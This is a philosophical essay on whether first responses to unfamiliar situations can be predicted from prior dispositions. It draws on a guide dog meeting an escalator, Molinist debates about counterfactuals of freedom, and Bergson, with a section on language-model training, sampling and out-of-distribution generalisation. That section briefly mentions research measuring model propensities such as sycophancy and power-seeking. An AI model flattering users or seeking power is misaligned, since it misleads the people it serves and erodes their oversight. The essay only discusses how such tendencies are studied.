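# Can responses to unfamiliar situations be predicted from existing tendencies?

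## What does it mean to say that a first response was predictable?

A first response is what a person, an animal or a machine does the first time it meets a particular kind of situation. Whether anyone can know such a response in advance is an old question in metaphysics, and a practical one for people who hire staff, train animals or release software that learns. One answer is that a forecast can succeed only where a tendency to give that response already exists. Another is that some first responses arise on the spot, and nothing that existed beforehand contains them. People argue about this in philosophy, psychology and machine learning, and part of the difficulty is that they use "predictable" in several senses.

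An invented case shows how these senses differ. A guide dog has learned to work on kerbs and stairs but has never been near an escalator. Its handler walks into an unfamiliar department store and asks for the steps. The dog leads the way to an escalator and stops with its front paws on the metal plate. When the handler tells it to go forward, it swings its body across the handler's legs, which nobody has seen it do before. When the handler phones the school, the trainer is not surprised and says that the response was predictable.

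The story is plausible. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lectures* describe dogs that mark a flight of stairs much as they mark a kerb, by putting their front paws on the first stair going up and their paws at the edge of the top stair going down. The lectures treat the escalator as a separate skill, with its own footwork and protective boots. Pilot Dogs, another American school, does not require its dogs to use escalators because some are uncomfortable on them, according to its *Working in Stores* (2023).

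The trainer could mean any of four things:

- The response was determined: the state of the world before the dog reached the plate, together with the laws of nature, allowed only this one.
- The response came from a disposition the dog already had.
- Somebody with full knowledge could have foreseen it.
- Somebody with only the behavioural record, meaning everything anyone had observed of the dog's responses so far, could have foreseen it.

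Someone who tells a handler that a dog's first response was predictable could mean two things. If she means that she could have foreseen it from the dog's record, she is claiming skill at prediction. If she means only that the response was determined, she has told the handler nothing specific to dogs, because the path of a falling leaf is determined too.

### Determinism, dispositions and chance

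Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, with the laws of nature, allows only one future. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* shows why the state must be complete. A woman looks up at night, notices Sirius and decides to stay outside a little longer. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not settle that decision, because the starlight had not yet reached the solar system. Settling it a month ahead would require the state of everything within a light-month, and what happens inside a dog's body is a very small part of that.

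A disposition, by contrast, is a property that a particular thing has now, in virtue of which it would respond in a certain way if certain conditions arose, whether or not they ever do. The standard example is fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, the guide dog is disposed to stop at kerbs even while it is asleep in its basket. Philosophers call the conditions the stimulus and the response the manifestation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dispositions*, 2006). Many states of mind seem to work like this too. Mumford (1998) writes in *Dispositions* that to have a belief is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances.

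"Tendency" is the looser word, meaning a disposition that may make a response more likely without guaranteeing it. The philosophers Manley and Wasserman, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offer a way to make it more precise. They consider all the fully specific ways the dog could come to a kerb, which differ in details such as wet pavement, a cat across the road, or a tired handler. The dog is disposed to stop at kerbs if it would stop in a suitable proportion of these cases, and more disposed than another dog if it would stop in a larger proportion. This account fits the way trainers talk, but it has a technical difficulty, since there are infinitely many cases and no obvious way to compare the sizes of infinite collections.

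Objective chance is a probability that is a feature of the world and would remain even if everything were known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* distinguishes it from degrees of belief. If the trainer gives the dog an 80 per cent chance of balking because she has never seen it on a moving floor, her figure expresses her ignorance. It would be an objective chance if it stayed at 80 per cent even when she knew every fact about the dog and the store. Philosophers dispute whether a determined event can have a chance strictly between 0 and 1. Emery, in *Chance and Determinism*, describes "no" as the very intuitive answer but observes that more and more philosophers say yes. The definition above implies that it can't, because complete knowledge of a deterministic world would leave no uncertainty.

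### What does not follow from determinism

Even if determinism is true and the dog's blocking move was settled a thousand years ago, the move need not have come from a disposition of the dog. If the handler had tripped and dragged the dog onto the escalator, the earlier state of the world would have guaranteed that the dog rode it, and a disposition to ride escalators would have played no part.

The philosopher Martin gives a subtler example. A dead electrical wire is connected to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live just in time, so the wire conducts when touched. This arrangement can work reliably even though the wire had no disposition to conduct until the conductor approached. Something similar could happen to a dog if the sight of moving steps changed the animal just before it responded.

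Some philosophers interpret the wire differently. On the simplest analysis, saying that a thing is disposed to do something in certain conditions just means that it would do it if those conditions arose. Choi and Gundersen defend this analysis and accept its consequence that the wire was live all along. Dispositions are then very easy to have, and even the dog that its handler dragged onto the steps had one. So a determinist who wants to conclude that a disposition was there beforehand must either accept this thin notion of a disposition or assume that the decisive causes lay in the dog. The definition given above requires a property of the dog that produces the response, so a determinist who uses it must make the assumption about causes.

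Foresight with full knowledge also needs extra premises. Determinism guarantees that the dog's response follows logically from a complete description of the world and its laws, as Laplace had in mind when he imagined a perfect predictor. But for a forecaster inside the world, an error too small for any instrument to detect can ruin the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an idealised billiard table with a convex obstacle on it. The ball's starting position and direction determine its whole path, but each bounce off the curved surface magnifies any difference between two shots, so after several bounces two nearly identical shots follow very different paths.

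Even with perfect measurement, some forecasts would fail. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red and a green light that flashes the opposite color to the one it is told it will flash. The box is deterministic and its program is easy to write, but no forecaster who has to tell it the forecast will get it right. A contrary person can defy a forecast in the same way. This is a minor worry with a guide dog, because the forecast can be kept from the dog. A trainer who speaks of full knowledge also probably means full knowledge of the dog and a good description of the store, rather than knowledge of the state of the universe.

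The difference between predicting from full knowledge and predicting from a record of past behaviour is especially large for a pseudorandom number generator. NIST, the American standards institute, defines this as a deterministic process that takes an input called a seed and produces values that appear random. With a cryptographic generator, someone who knows the seed can compute the next million numbers, but someone who has only the last million can in practice only guess. Dogs are not designed to hide how they work, but two dogs could have identical records on kerbs and stairs and still respond differently to an escalator, since many different habits fit one record. Predicting a new response from the record requires assuming that whatever shaped the old responses will also shape the new one, and that the record shows what it was.

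Behaviour can also be predictable without determinism. If every guide dog had an irreducible one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a kerb, determinism would be false, but trainers would still predict very reliably that a dog would stop at a kerb.

Predictability also depends on how finely one describes the response. "It will stop at the plate" is a safer forecast than "it will press its left flank against the handler's knees within two seconds". On the billiard table, the sequence of the ball's positions will look random if one records only which quarter of the table it is in every thirty seconds, but not if one records which two-centimetre square it is in ten times a second. A claim that a response was predictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which response, under what description, and from what information.

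### How new is new?

Whether a response counts as a first response depends on how one sorts situations into kinds. In American Foundation for the Blind's *Broadening Our Experiences* (2006), a new handler describes learning to ride escalators with Paige, a guide dog already trained on them. Paige was apprehensive in unfamiliar shops but comfortable after two rides, and in the store where she had trained, she went straight to the escalator. Her apprehension could count as a first response to the particular escalators in the unfamiliar shops, but not to escalators in general, and a dog may not sort situations as people do.

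Sometimes a new situation produces an old response. Guiding Eyes for the Blind's *Stairs and Escalators* (2023) warns handlers about open-backed, perforated steel and spiral stairs. A dog that stops at the top of its first steel staircase does what it has done at every other staircase. The invented dog's stop on the escalator plate is also an old response to a new situation.

A first response can also be a new combination of old ones. Guiding Eyes for the Blind teaches a dog riding an escalator to stop at the plate, walk on at "Let's go", stay still while the steps carry it, and walk off. A dog that knows stairs and can hold a stay may already be able to do each of these things, even if it has never done them in that order.

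Other responses are ones nobody has seen from the dog before. The record has no earlier instance of the swing across the handler's legs, for example, but perhaps the dog did the same to its littermates as a puppy and nobody wrote it down.

Responses that need a new concept are the hardest to judge. Direction of travel matters on an escalator, and the schools leave it to the handler to check, by feeling whether the handrail is moving away. Suppose that the dog, at its first pair of escalators, passed the one running towards it and led the handler to the one running away. It might have understood something about which way the steps carry a passenger, a distinction it never needed at kerbs and stairs. It might also just dislike things that move towards its face, and more tests would be needed to tell. A forecaster who had never thought about direction either could not have written this forecast.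 Success in forecasting responses to one kind of novelty is therefore weak evidence about another. For example, a hundred correct forecasts that the dog would stop at odd staircases would be very little evidence that its choice of escalator could be forecast.

### Two views of the dog at the escalator

The dispositional view is that a first response can be predicted only because a disposition to give it already exists. If the trainer's forecast was more than luck, the trainer had picked up on something that was already true of the dog when it had met only kerbs and stairs.

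The creative view is that some first responses are not fixed by or contained in anything that exists beforehand. The dog's block across the handler's legs may be one of them. If so, it came into being at the escalator, no matter how well anyone knew the dog.

Both views leave room for chance. The dog may be disposed to block seven times in ten and retreat the other three, so a forecaster can know the exact odds and still get the outcome wrong. A defender of the creative view can also accept chance events, while holding that randomness alone does not make a response original. So settling whether real chance exists, which Charles Sanders Peirce and Paul Carus debated in the 1890s, would not by itself decide between the two views.

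### The same questions about a trained machine

A language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, a very large collection of adjustable numbers. The program predicts the next fragment of some text, and a procedure measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats across enormous quantities of text. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter round of training that starts from the finished weights and uses a smaller set of examples chosen to bring out some behaviour. If training corresponds to the dog's months at school, fine-tuning is something like the optional escalator lesson. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned models on just 50 demonstrations of a single trait.

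Training uses randomness to set the initial weights and to shuffle the training examples. Both come from a pseudorandom generator, whose output is determined by a number called the training seed. Training again with the same seed, data and program produces the same model, apart from small hardware effects. A different seed produces different weights, and the resulting model may match the original on everything in the training data but differ from it elsewhere.

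Chance also enters when the model is used. The model gives every possible next fragment of text a score, and the program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one fragment at random according to them. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how often less likely fragments are drawn, by making each fragment's probability proportional to exp(score/T). If two fragments have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent when T is 1, they have probabilities of about 94 and 6 per cent when T is 0.5. When T is close to zero, the likelier one is drawn practically every time. Hunter and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so the same question could produce different answers on different occasions.

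The randomness in a model's answer is usually not objective chance, since the draw comes from a seeded generator. Anyone who has the weights, the input and the sampling seed can run the model in advance and see its answer, hardware effects aside. Nobody can do the same for a dog that has yet to meet an escalator. But running the model in advance only works for situations that somebody has thought of, and for the rest one would want to understand the weights themselves. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) expresses the hope that fully understanding a model's inner workings may let people predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but concedes that failures to generalise remain hard to detect with current methods. A user who has only seen the model's past answers lacks that understanding and has to predict from those answers alone.

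Inputs are out of distribution when they differ in kind from those in the system's training. *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) illustrates this with an object-recognition program and two pictures of lions, one in its natural habitat and one on a city street. A program that had partly relied on the surroundings to recognise lions could go wrong when the surroundings change. For a dog that has only encountered kerbs and stairs, an escalator is out of distribution. A steel staircase is a borderline case, and there is no agreed way to measure how far an input is from earlier ones.

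Researchers who study language models also use the word "propensity". Hunter and colleagues use it for stable behavioural dispositions, such as sycophancy (flattering the user) or power-seeking, which they measure by giving a model many test questions and having another model score the answers. Some philosophers instead use "propensity" to mean objective chance. A measured propensity to flatter is an average over many questions and sampled answers, so even a fully deterministic computer can have one.

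## Must a tendency exist before it is first shown?

The dispositional view rests on an argument that its holders seldom write out. Suppose the guide dog's trainer had noted down, before the dog ever met an escalator, that it would stop at the metal plate. The argument then runs:

1. The trainer's forecast was correct, and not by luck.
2. A forecast that is correct without luck needs something already true of the dog: that it would stop at the plate if it came to one.
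3. A truth about what the dog would do needs a basis in how the dog is now.
4. A present property of the dog in virtue of which it would stop is a disposition to stop.
5. So the dog had the disposition before it first showed it.

Step 4 only repeats the definition of a disposition, so the argument depends mostly on step 3. The claim that the dog stopped at a kerb this morning has an obvious basis in that event. No such event supports the claim that it would stop at an escalator, and none ever will if the dog spends its whole life in a village without escalators.

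### David at Keilah

The closest examination of that step comes from a theological dispute that began in the 1580s between Jesuits and Dominicans over how God can govern history if people act freely. The Jesuits held that an act is free only if neither logic nor prior causes determine it. Luis de Molina, a Jesuit, answered that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation, and arranges the situations accordingly. He called this middle knowledge because it lies between God's knowledge of what is merely possible and of what is actual. His modern followers are called Molinists. The dispute is useful here because it concerns acts assumed to be undetermined, so nobody can settle what a person would do by appealing to the state of the whole world.

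The Jesuits' favourite evidence was a story in the first book of Samuel. David has rescued the city of Keilah from the Philistines and is staying there with his men when he hears that King Saul plans to besiege it. Using an ephod, apparently an instrument that gave yes-or-no answers, he asks God whether Saul will come and whether the men of Keilah will hand him over. God answers yes to both. David leaves for the hills, so Saul never besieges the city and its people never hand David over. The Jesuits concluded that God knew what Saul would freely have done if David had stayed.

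The philosopher Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, doubts that there was any such fact to know. He claims that neither "Saul would besiege the city" nor "Saul would not besiege the city" was ever true, because he can find nothing that would make either of them true. An actual siege would make the first true, but there was none. A logical connection between David's staying and Saul's coming is implausible. A causal connection would work, but then Saul's act would be determined and so not free. The remaining candidates are Saul's intentions, desires and character.

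Adams accepts that Saul's character and intentions make it true that he would *probably* besiege the city. They support nothing stronger, because a free agent can act out of character, change his mind, or fail to do what he intended. A probability is enough for David to act on prudently, but not enough for Molina's God, who is supposed to know infallibly what would definitely happen.

Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, had an objection to this. To say that Saul would probably come, he argued, can only mean that "Saul would come" is probably true, and anyone who says so has accepted, a little nervously, that it is true. Adams understands the word differently. If David had stayed, there would have been facts, partly about Saul's intentions and character, that made a siege probable. "Probably" mainly describes the dispositions or tendencies there would have been, whether or not anyone knew about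 them. (Some philosophers treat tendencies as a third kind of modality, alongside necessity and possibility.)

Suárez also held that one of the two claims must be true, because either Saul would come or he would not. Adams answers that one can deny both by saying that he might or might not. Craig (2001), in *Middle Knowledge, Truth-Makers, and the "Grounding Objection"*, a defence of Molina, concedes that Suárez's rule does not always hold. If Suárez had scratched his head on 8 June 1582, there need be no fact about whether a particular American philosopher would have scratched his own on 8 June 1982. But Craig thinks the rule plausible when the conditional specifies the circumstances completely, including the whole history of the world up to the choice, because the agent must then either do the act or not do it. Davison (2004), in *Craig on the Grounding Objection to Middle Knowledge*, replies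 that this comes close to begging the question. Everyone agrees that Saul would have done one or the other, but they dispute whether there is a fact about which he would have done.

Adams himself raises the most awkward case for his view. If he had asked a butcher for a pound of ground beef, and the butcher had some, the butcher would certainly have sold it to him. It sounds absurdly cautious to say only that he "probably" would have. Adams considers three explanations. There may be a minute chance of refusal that everybody ignores. The butcher's character and habits may causally determine the sale, in which case he is not free in the strong sense. Or they may make the sale absolutely certain without determining it, which Adams finds least plausible because he can't see what "making certain" would then consist in. He admits he is not altogether content with either of the other two. But a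 defender of dispositions can accept either, since on both, our confidence in the sale rests on the butcher's character, habits and desires, and on the absence of any motive to refuse.

### Can there be a truth with nothing behind it?

Alvin Plantinga, who reinvented Molina's theory in the 1970s, tried to persuade Adams with the example of Curley Smith, a fictional mayor of Boston who took a $35,000 bribe to drop his opposition to a freeway. Plantinga thought Curley would surely also have taken $36,000. Adams agreed, but said this was true because Curley did take a bribe and an extra $1,000 would not have made him any less likely to. No such fact supports a claim about what Saul would have done, because he never besieged Keilah. Forecasting a first response raises the same difficulty, because the response has not happened yet.

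Plantinga also borrows an account of conditionals from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On this account, "if David stayed, Saul would besiege the city" is true if some possible world in which David stays and Saul besieges it is more similar to the actual world than any in which David stays and Saul does not. Adams objects that the result depends on which similarities count. If all of them count, the results are strange. A world in which David stays, Saul acts out of character, and Israel's later history goes much as it really did may well be more like ours than one in which Saul besieges the city and David perhaps dies. If only causal laws and people's characters count, the account leads back to the candidates that Adams has already rejected.

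Another defence compares claims about what would happen with claims about what will happen. Suppose Jones will freely write a letter tomorrow. Nothing today makes this inevitable, yet many people would say it is already true that he will write it, simply because he will. Otte (1987), in *A defense of middle knowledge*, sees no reason why "would" claims should be in a worse position than "will" claims. One kind corresponds to what would happen and the other to what will happen, and present facts settle neither. Hunt (1990), in *Middle Knowledge*, answers that "will" is tied to the actual world and "would" is not, since the letter gets written at some point but the siege never takes place. If that difference didn't matter, Hunt adds, one could equally argue that "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" is as problematic as "If Pompey had extended an olive branch, Caesar would have remained in Gaul", since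 neither corresponds to anything present or future.

Otte's comparison does expose a gap in step 2 of the dispositional argument. "The dog will stop at the plate on Tuesday" could be true on Monday because of what happens on Tuesday rather than because of the dog's present state. But the trainer can't observe Tuesday's events in advance, so whatever makes her forecast better than a guess must already exist on Monday.

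Other Molinists reject the demand for a basis. Plantinga finds it much clearer that some claims about what people would freely do are at least possibly true than that truths in general need grounds. Craig adds that many truths lack the sort of ground that critics want. For example, it is true that dinosaurs are extinct, though no dinosaur exists to make it true. If a ground is needed, he offers what he calls counterfacts. The fact that he would buy a Mercedes if he were rich makes the claim that he would do so true. Craig also objects that his opponents ask what *causes* these claims to be true, when making something true is not a causal matter. That objection applies to only part of Adams's case. In *Plantinga on the Problem of Evil*, Adams (1985) does ask what causes them to be true, but he thinks it is a more serious problem to say what it would be for them to be true.

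Davison, who is inclined to be a Molinist himself, thinks the critics need only claim that a truth about a specific human being must be explained by that person's actual situation, not that every truth has a ground of a certain kind. He finds counterfacts unsatisfying because a counterfact is as mysterious as the truth it is supposed to support. In *Ducking Friendly Fire*, Craig (2006) replies with a counterexample. It is true that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo, although he is no longer in any situation. Craig also suspects that the demand for an explanation is a disguised denial of free will, since nothing explains why Jones chose to write to his wife if he did so freely.

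Craig has a point about explanation, but he also allows that the claim about Jones has everything it needs to make it true. Jones is writing, and Napoleon was defeated. The claim about Saul's siege has only a counterfact to support it, and whether counterfacts can support anything is the point in dispute.

Plantinga also suggested attaching the fact to the person: Curley *is such that* he would freely have taken the bribe. Suárez said something similar about possible agents. Each has either the property of being one who would freely do the act or the property of being one who would freely refrain, and nothing else about the agent or his surroundings determines which. Adams says he has no conception of such a property. Guleserian (2008), in *Ontological Determination and the Grounding Objection to Counterfactuals of Freedom*, takes Plantinga's suggestion more seriously but argues that it defeats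 its own purpose. If Curley is such that he would take the bribe, and somebody offers it, these facts together guarantee that he takes it, so he is not free in the sense that Molinists need.

Adams (1991), in *An Anti-Molinist Argument*, reaches the same conclusion through an argument about the order of explanation. Molina's God consults these truths when deciding whom to create, so they must be settled, in that order, before Curley exists. It is hard to see how the choice could then be up to Curley. The argument assumes that nothing prior to a free choice can be inconsistent with choosing otherwise. Adams calls this easily the most debatable of his assumptions and expects Molinists to attack it.

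Koons (2022), in *Some Puzzles About Molinist Conditionals*, uses arguments by Dean Zimmerman to construct a dilemma that also matters for forecasting. Suppose it is true that a person would freely make a certain choice in a certain kind of situation. If she met that kind of situation a thousand times, God could predict the same choice every time, so the choice hardly looks undetermined. Suppose instead that each such truth is about one choice on one occasion. Then it could depend on some tiny event in the remote past that had no noticeable effect on her situation. Zimmerman calls such truths "voodoo conditionals."

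The Molinists have shown that step 3 can be questioned, since it isn't absurd to suppose that a truth about what someone would do has no basis in that person. But an ordinary forecaster couldn't use such a truth, because it would leave no trace in Saul's conduct, plans or body, and David could learn it only from God. Ordinary forecasters have to work from evidence about things like intentions, habits, training and anatomy. Step 3 should therefore be weakened to say that if an ordinary forecaster can have *evidence* for what an agent would do, something about the present situation must connect that evidence with the response. That something need not be entirely in the agent. Martin's dead wire conducts reliably because of its device, but somebody who knew only about the wire could not have predicted that it would conduct.

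### What is a disposition when nothing is happening?

Even if a forecast needs some present basis, we still need to say what that basis is. William Hasker, another critic of Molinism, says that "if the glass were struck, it would shatter" is true because of the glass's nature, causal powers and tendencies. Craig is willing to say that the glass's fragility makes this statement true, but not that its molecular structure does, because under different laws of nature the same structure might not make glass fragile. This leaves open what fragility is, if not the structure, while the glass sits unstruck in a cupboard for years.

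The simplest answer is the conditional analysis, which Choi and Gundersen defend. It holds that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. If this is right, step 5 of the dispositional argument adds nothing to step 2, because "the dog would stop at the plate" and "the dog has a disposition to stop there" state the same fact.

Counterexamples have persuaded many philosophers to reject the view that an object has a disposition only if it would display that disposition under the right conditions. In a variant of Martin's dead-wire example, the wire is live and a device cuts the current whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire seems to have a disposition to conduct up to the moment of contact, but it would not conduct if touched. Philosophers call a disposition finkish when the conditions that should trigger it remove it. A mask leaves the disposition in place but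 stops it from showing. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would survive a fall. A poison is still a poison if the person who swallows it has taken the antidote.

Suppose a guide dog is disposed to bolt from loud machinery, but its handler speaks to it whenever a machine starts up. If the handler's voice removes the fear before the dog can move, the disposition is finkish. If the dog is just as frightened and only the handler's grip on the harness keeps it there, the disposition is masked. An observer sees the dog standing still in both cases. But if another person took the harness and said nothing, the dog might bolt, which would surprise anyone who had relied on its record.

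David Lewis proposed a repair in 1997. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property, such as a molecular structure, that would combine with a blow to break it *if the glass kept that property for long enough*. The live wire passes this test, because it would have conducted if the device had not changed its electrical state. The packed glass is harder to accommodate, because it keeps its structure throughout the fall and still doesn't break. The test could also require normal conditions or no interference, but interference would then need a definition other than "whatever stops the glass from breaking".

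Finks and masks therefore support the view that a disposition is more than the truth of a conditional. They also show that a forecaster who knows the disposition still needs to know whether anything in the new situation would remove it or keep it from showing. This is difficult when nobody has seen the agent in such a situation.

### A licence or a state

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that it is a mistake to look for a hidden thing behind a disposition. Calling a glass brittle allows people to infer "it broke" from "a stone hit it", but doesn't report anything going on in the glass. Vanity works the same way. When a man boasts to a stranger out of vanity, he is doing one of the things he can be relied on to do when he sees a chance to be admired. No inner event of vanity caused him to boast. A vain man also drops names, fishes for compliments and sulks when others get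 the attention.

D. M. Armstrong disagreed, holding in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) that a disposition is a state of the thing that has it. On his view, the brittleness of a glass is in fact something about its molecular structure, and a person's dispositions are states of the brain. He gives the example of a piece of rubber that stretched when somebody pulled it on Monday but was not pulled on Tuesday. Armstrong can justify the belief that it would have stretched on Tuesday by saying that it was still in the same state. If there is no such state, and the disposition consists only in what the rubber does or would do, it is hard to say why Monday's stretching is evidence about Tuesday.

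Ryle could reply that rubber's consistent behavior in the past entitles people to the inference. That is a fair account of people's confidence, but it doesn't explain why the inference keeps working. Armstrong's argument is strong on that point. Such an explanation is needed more for a first response than for Tuesday's rubber, because there has been no earlier response of the same kind.

Ryle's account does, however, allow predictions about new situations. Vanity shows itself in indefinitely many ways rather than in a single habit, such as boasting to strangers at parties. Somebody who knows that a man is vain can therefore predict how he will behave the first time a television crew arrives, even if the man has never been near a camera. On Armstrong's account, the relevant brain state exists before the crew arrives, but in 1968 nobody could describe it. Even with a complete description, predicting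 the man's behaviour would also require the laws that connect such states with behaviour. Craig reports that Armstrong's later account of what makes it true that a glass is fragile includes the laws of nature as well as the glass's molecular structure.

The two accounts can be combined in practice. Ryle describes what people do when they predict from someone's character, and Armstrong describes what must exist for those predictions to keep succeeding. The dispositional argument depends on something like the state Armstrong describes, but the person predicting need not have seen it.

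### The sleeping power of opium

At the end of Molière's *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), doctors ask a candidate why opium puts people to sleep. He replies in mock Latin that it has a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the chorus is delighted. The joke is that "dormitive virtue" just means a power to put people to sleep, so the candidate has told the doctors what they already knew.

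The guide dog's trainer can be ridiculed in the same way. When the dog swings its body across its handler's legs, the trainer explains that it had a disposition to block. If it had backed away, she could have credited it with a disposition to retreat, and if it had lain down on the plate, with a disposition to lie down on moving metal. A disposition named after the dog acts will fit anything the dog does. The dispositional view would then be impossible to refute and useless for predicting what the next dog will do.

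The candidate's answer has some content, because it attributes the patient's sleep to the opium. He might instead have dozed off because it was late or because of the wine he took with the drug. Likewise, the trainer's explanation implies that the dog blocked without the handler pulling it into position. But this kind of information comes after the event and wouldn't have helped anyone predict it.

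The disposition can be identified before the response, from other evidence, and this answers the charge. Chemists isolated morphine from opium early in the nineteenth century, so someone who finds it in an unlabelled bottle can now predict what a dose will do before anyone drinks from it, and the prediction could be wrong. Past behaviour can also provide the evidence. If the school's notes show that the dog has put itself between its handler and a reversing car, a runaway trolley and a swinging gate, the trainer can write "comes between the handler and moving things" in its file and predict that it will block the handler's way at an escalator. If it walks onto the steps instead, she has to cross the line out or find what masked the tendency. She needs evidence of the mask too, because otherwise she could use one to excuse every failed prediction.

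The line in the file says nothing about escalators, which is what makes it useful. A separate disposition for every response, such as "blocks at department-store escalators", could only be supported by watching the dog do it. A broader one can gather support from cars and gates and then risk being wrong about something new. So step 5 of the argument has to be read broadly. What exists beforehand, and what the forecaster can find out about, is usually a general tendency that covers the new response along with many familiar ones. Whether every detail of the new response was also there beforehand is a further matter. (The French philosopher Henri Bergson denied that even the possibility of a new thing exists before the thing does.)

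Anyone who claims to have found a disposition needs other evidence for it, but the disposition can exist without that evidence. Opium put people to sleep for thousands of years before anyone knew what was in it. Likewise, a dog may have a tendency that no test has yet revealed, though nobody would be justified in basing a prediction on it.

Suárez's property does badly by this standard. Nothing else about Saul would show that he was an agent who would freely besiege Keilah, so saying he had the property only repeats that he would do it. Saul's intention is a much better candidate. There was evidence for it before any siege could begin, since David had already heard of Saul's plans when he sent for the ephod.

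## Are some first responses created on the spot?

The line "comes between the handler and moving things" in the guide dog's file isn't enough for the trainer to predict which flank the dog will use to block its handler's way or how long it will hesitate. She would probably attribute this to a lack of detail in the file. Defenders of the creative view think that in some cases, mostly human ones, no amount of detail would be enough, because part of what a person does in a new situation does not exist until the person does it. They have argued for this from the nature of time, how people know themselves, what it takes to predict an invention, and how people solve problems when they don't know what will work.

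### Paul and Peter

The argument from time is the oldest of these. In *Time and Free Will* (1889), Bergson imagines that Peter has to make a serious decision, and that Paul, a philosopher living at the same time or some centuries earlier, knows all the conditions under which Peter will act. Bergson asks whether Paul could predict Peter's choice with certainty.

Bergson's argument allows for ordinary forecasts, such as a customer's expectation that the butcher will sell him ground beef. He thinks that when we say a friend will very probably act in a certain way, we are judging the friend's present character, which means his past. People seldom change suddenly, and everyone can agree that some acts suit a person and others don't. Bergson disputes the determinist's further claim that the forecast would improve with every condition the forecaster learned, and would become infallible once he knew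 them all.

Knowing all the conditions of Peter's choice would include knowing his feelings and how strong they are. Peter doesn't have to measure his jealousy, because its strength is what it is like to feel it. If Paul isn't feeling it, he has only an idea of it, and he must decide how much it counts against, for example, Peter's sense of duty. According to Bergson, Paul can learn this only from what Peter goes on to do, but that is what Paul is supposed to predict.

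The alternative is for Paul to live through Peter's states himself. He can't skip events that seem unimportant, because nobody can tell which ones are until they see what they lead to. Nor can he shorten a feeling, even by a second, because its effects build up for as long as it lasts. He would have to live Peter's whole life at the same speed. Bergson concludes that Paul would then be Peter, and that at the moment of decision he would be acting, with nothing left to foresee.

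Bergson thinks people resist this conclusion because astronomers can predict eclipses. He asks us to imagine a mischievous spirit that makes everything in the universe move twice as fast. The astronomers' equations would still work, because *t* is only a count of how many times one movement repeats during another. This is also why an astronomer can calculate several centuries of movement in a few minutes. But a grief that lasted half as many days would be a different grief, because it would lack thousands of the impressions that formed it.

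Paul could get his weights from Peter's earlier decisions, so the argument is weak where it claims that he can get them only from the decision he is trying to predict. If Peter acted out of jealousy rather than duty in three previous quarrels, Paul can give jealousy a large weight before the fourth, and he may turn out to be wrong. Bergson would answer that Peter's jealousy in the fourth quarrel is a new feeling because Peter now remembers the first three. He holds that even the simplest feeling is new when it returns. That may be so, but Paul can investigate how much difference the memory makes, and Bergson himself says that sudden changes of character are rare.

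The second half of Bergson's argument can also be avoided, because foreseeing a choice doesn't require a perfect match. Suppose that Paul lives Peter's life a day ahead of him while a third person watches. Bergson would say this is impossible, because any difference in the men's bodies or places in time would make their experiences differ, and without any difference they would be one man. But the watcher only needs Paul to resemble Peter closely enough in whatever matters to the choice. People rely on the same kind of match when they run a copy of a language model to learn its answer beforehand. Bergson would call this seeing the answer, since he thinks all foreseeing is really seeing, but the watcher still knows Peter's choice in advance.

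The part of Bergson's argument that survives is that if a decision really depends on a whole life, there may be no quicker or simpler way to predict it correctly every time than to wait for the person to live that life. This would limit infallible forecasts of great decisions, which make up most of Bergson's free acts. Dolbeault (2020), in *Bergson's Theory of Free Will*, explains that freedom comes in degrees for Bergson, with habitual and some impulsive acts the least free. Most of what people do on their first visit to a particular supermarket would also rank low.

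### Why Bergson also rejects chance

Bergson thinks a misleading picture is why Peter's choice may seem to be necessarily a matter of chance if nothing fixes it beforehand. He draws the picture as a line from M to O, which forks there into branches to X and Y. Peter travels along the line, hesitates at O, and takes the branch to X. Defenders of free will say he could have gone to Y with everything else just as it was. Determinists say he had some reason for going to X, so Y was never really open to him.

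Bergson objects that nobody can draw the fork until Peter has decided. While Peter deliberates, he and his ideas of what he might do keep changing, so he does not have two roads in front of him. Without the drawing, Bergson says, the determinists claim only that Peter did what he did, and their opponents claim only that he had not done it before he did it.

The fork also allows for chance. If Peter could go either way at O with no difference in himself or the world, then nothing about him explains why he went to X. Dolbeault observes that such a choice looks exactly like chance. But Bergson thinks a free act springs from the whole personality and resembles it, as a work of art sometimes resembles the artist. A choice made by chance would not resemble Peter in this way. Peirce, unlike Bergson, did look to real chance as a source of novelty.

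It is then hard to see how an act could come from Peter's character without his character settling it in advance. Dolbeault answers by separating the claim that every event has a cause from the claim that causes act according to laws. Only the second claim implies that the effect was fixed before it occurred. Bergson accepts that free acts have causes but denies that these causes act according to laws. In Dolbeault's reconstruction, he argues that a person's whole past goes into his deepest feelings and aspirations, so each of them is unique. But a law can govern only repeatable things, so no law governs how these feelings develop.

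Uniqueness alone doesn't support that conclusion. The Earth's atmosphere has probably never been in the same state twice, but physical laws apply to it because pressure, temperature and moisture recur in different combinations. Dolbeault accepts that physics works like this, with a few typical qualities that differ only in quantity. Bergson therefore needs the stronger claim that a mind has no such recurring features, even in its simplest feelings. Ryle's vain man is a difficult case for Bergson, because the man's first meeting with a television crew is unique, yet his behaviour surprises nobody who knows him. Bergson could reply that vanity belongs to the surface of the self. But then his argument covers only acts that come from deeper down, and a forecaster would need a way to recognise those before they happen.

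### Was *Hamlet* possible before Shakespeare wrote it?

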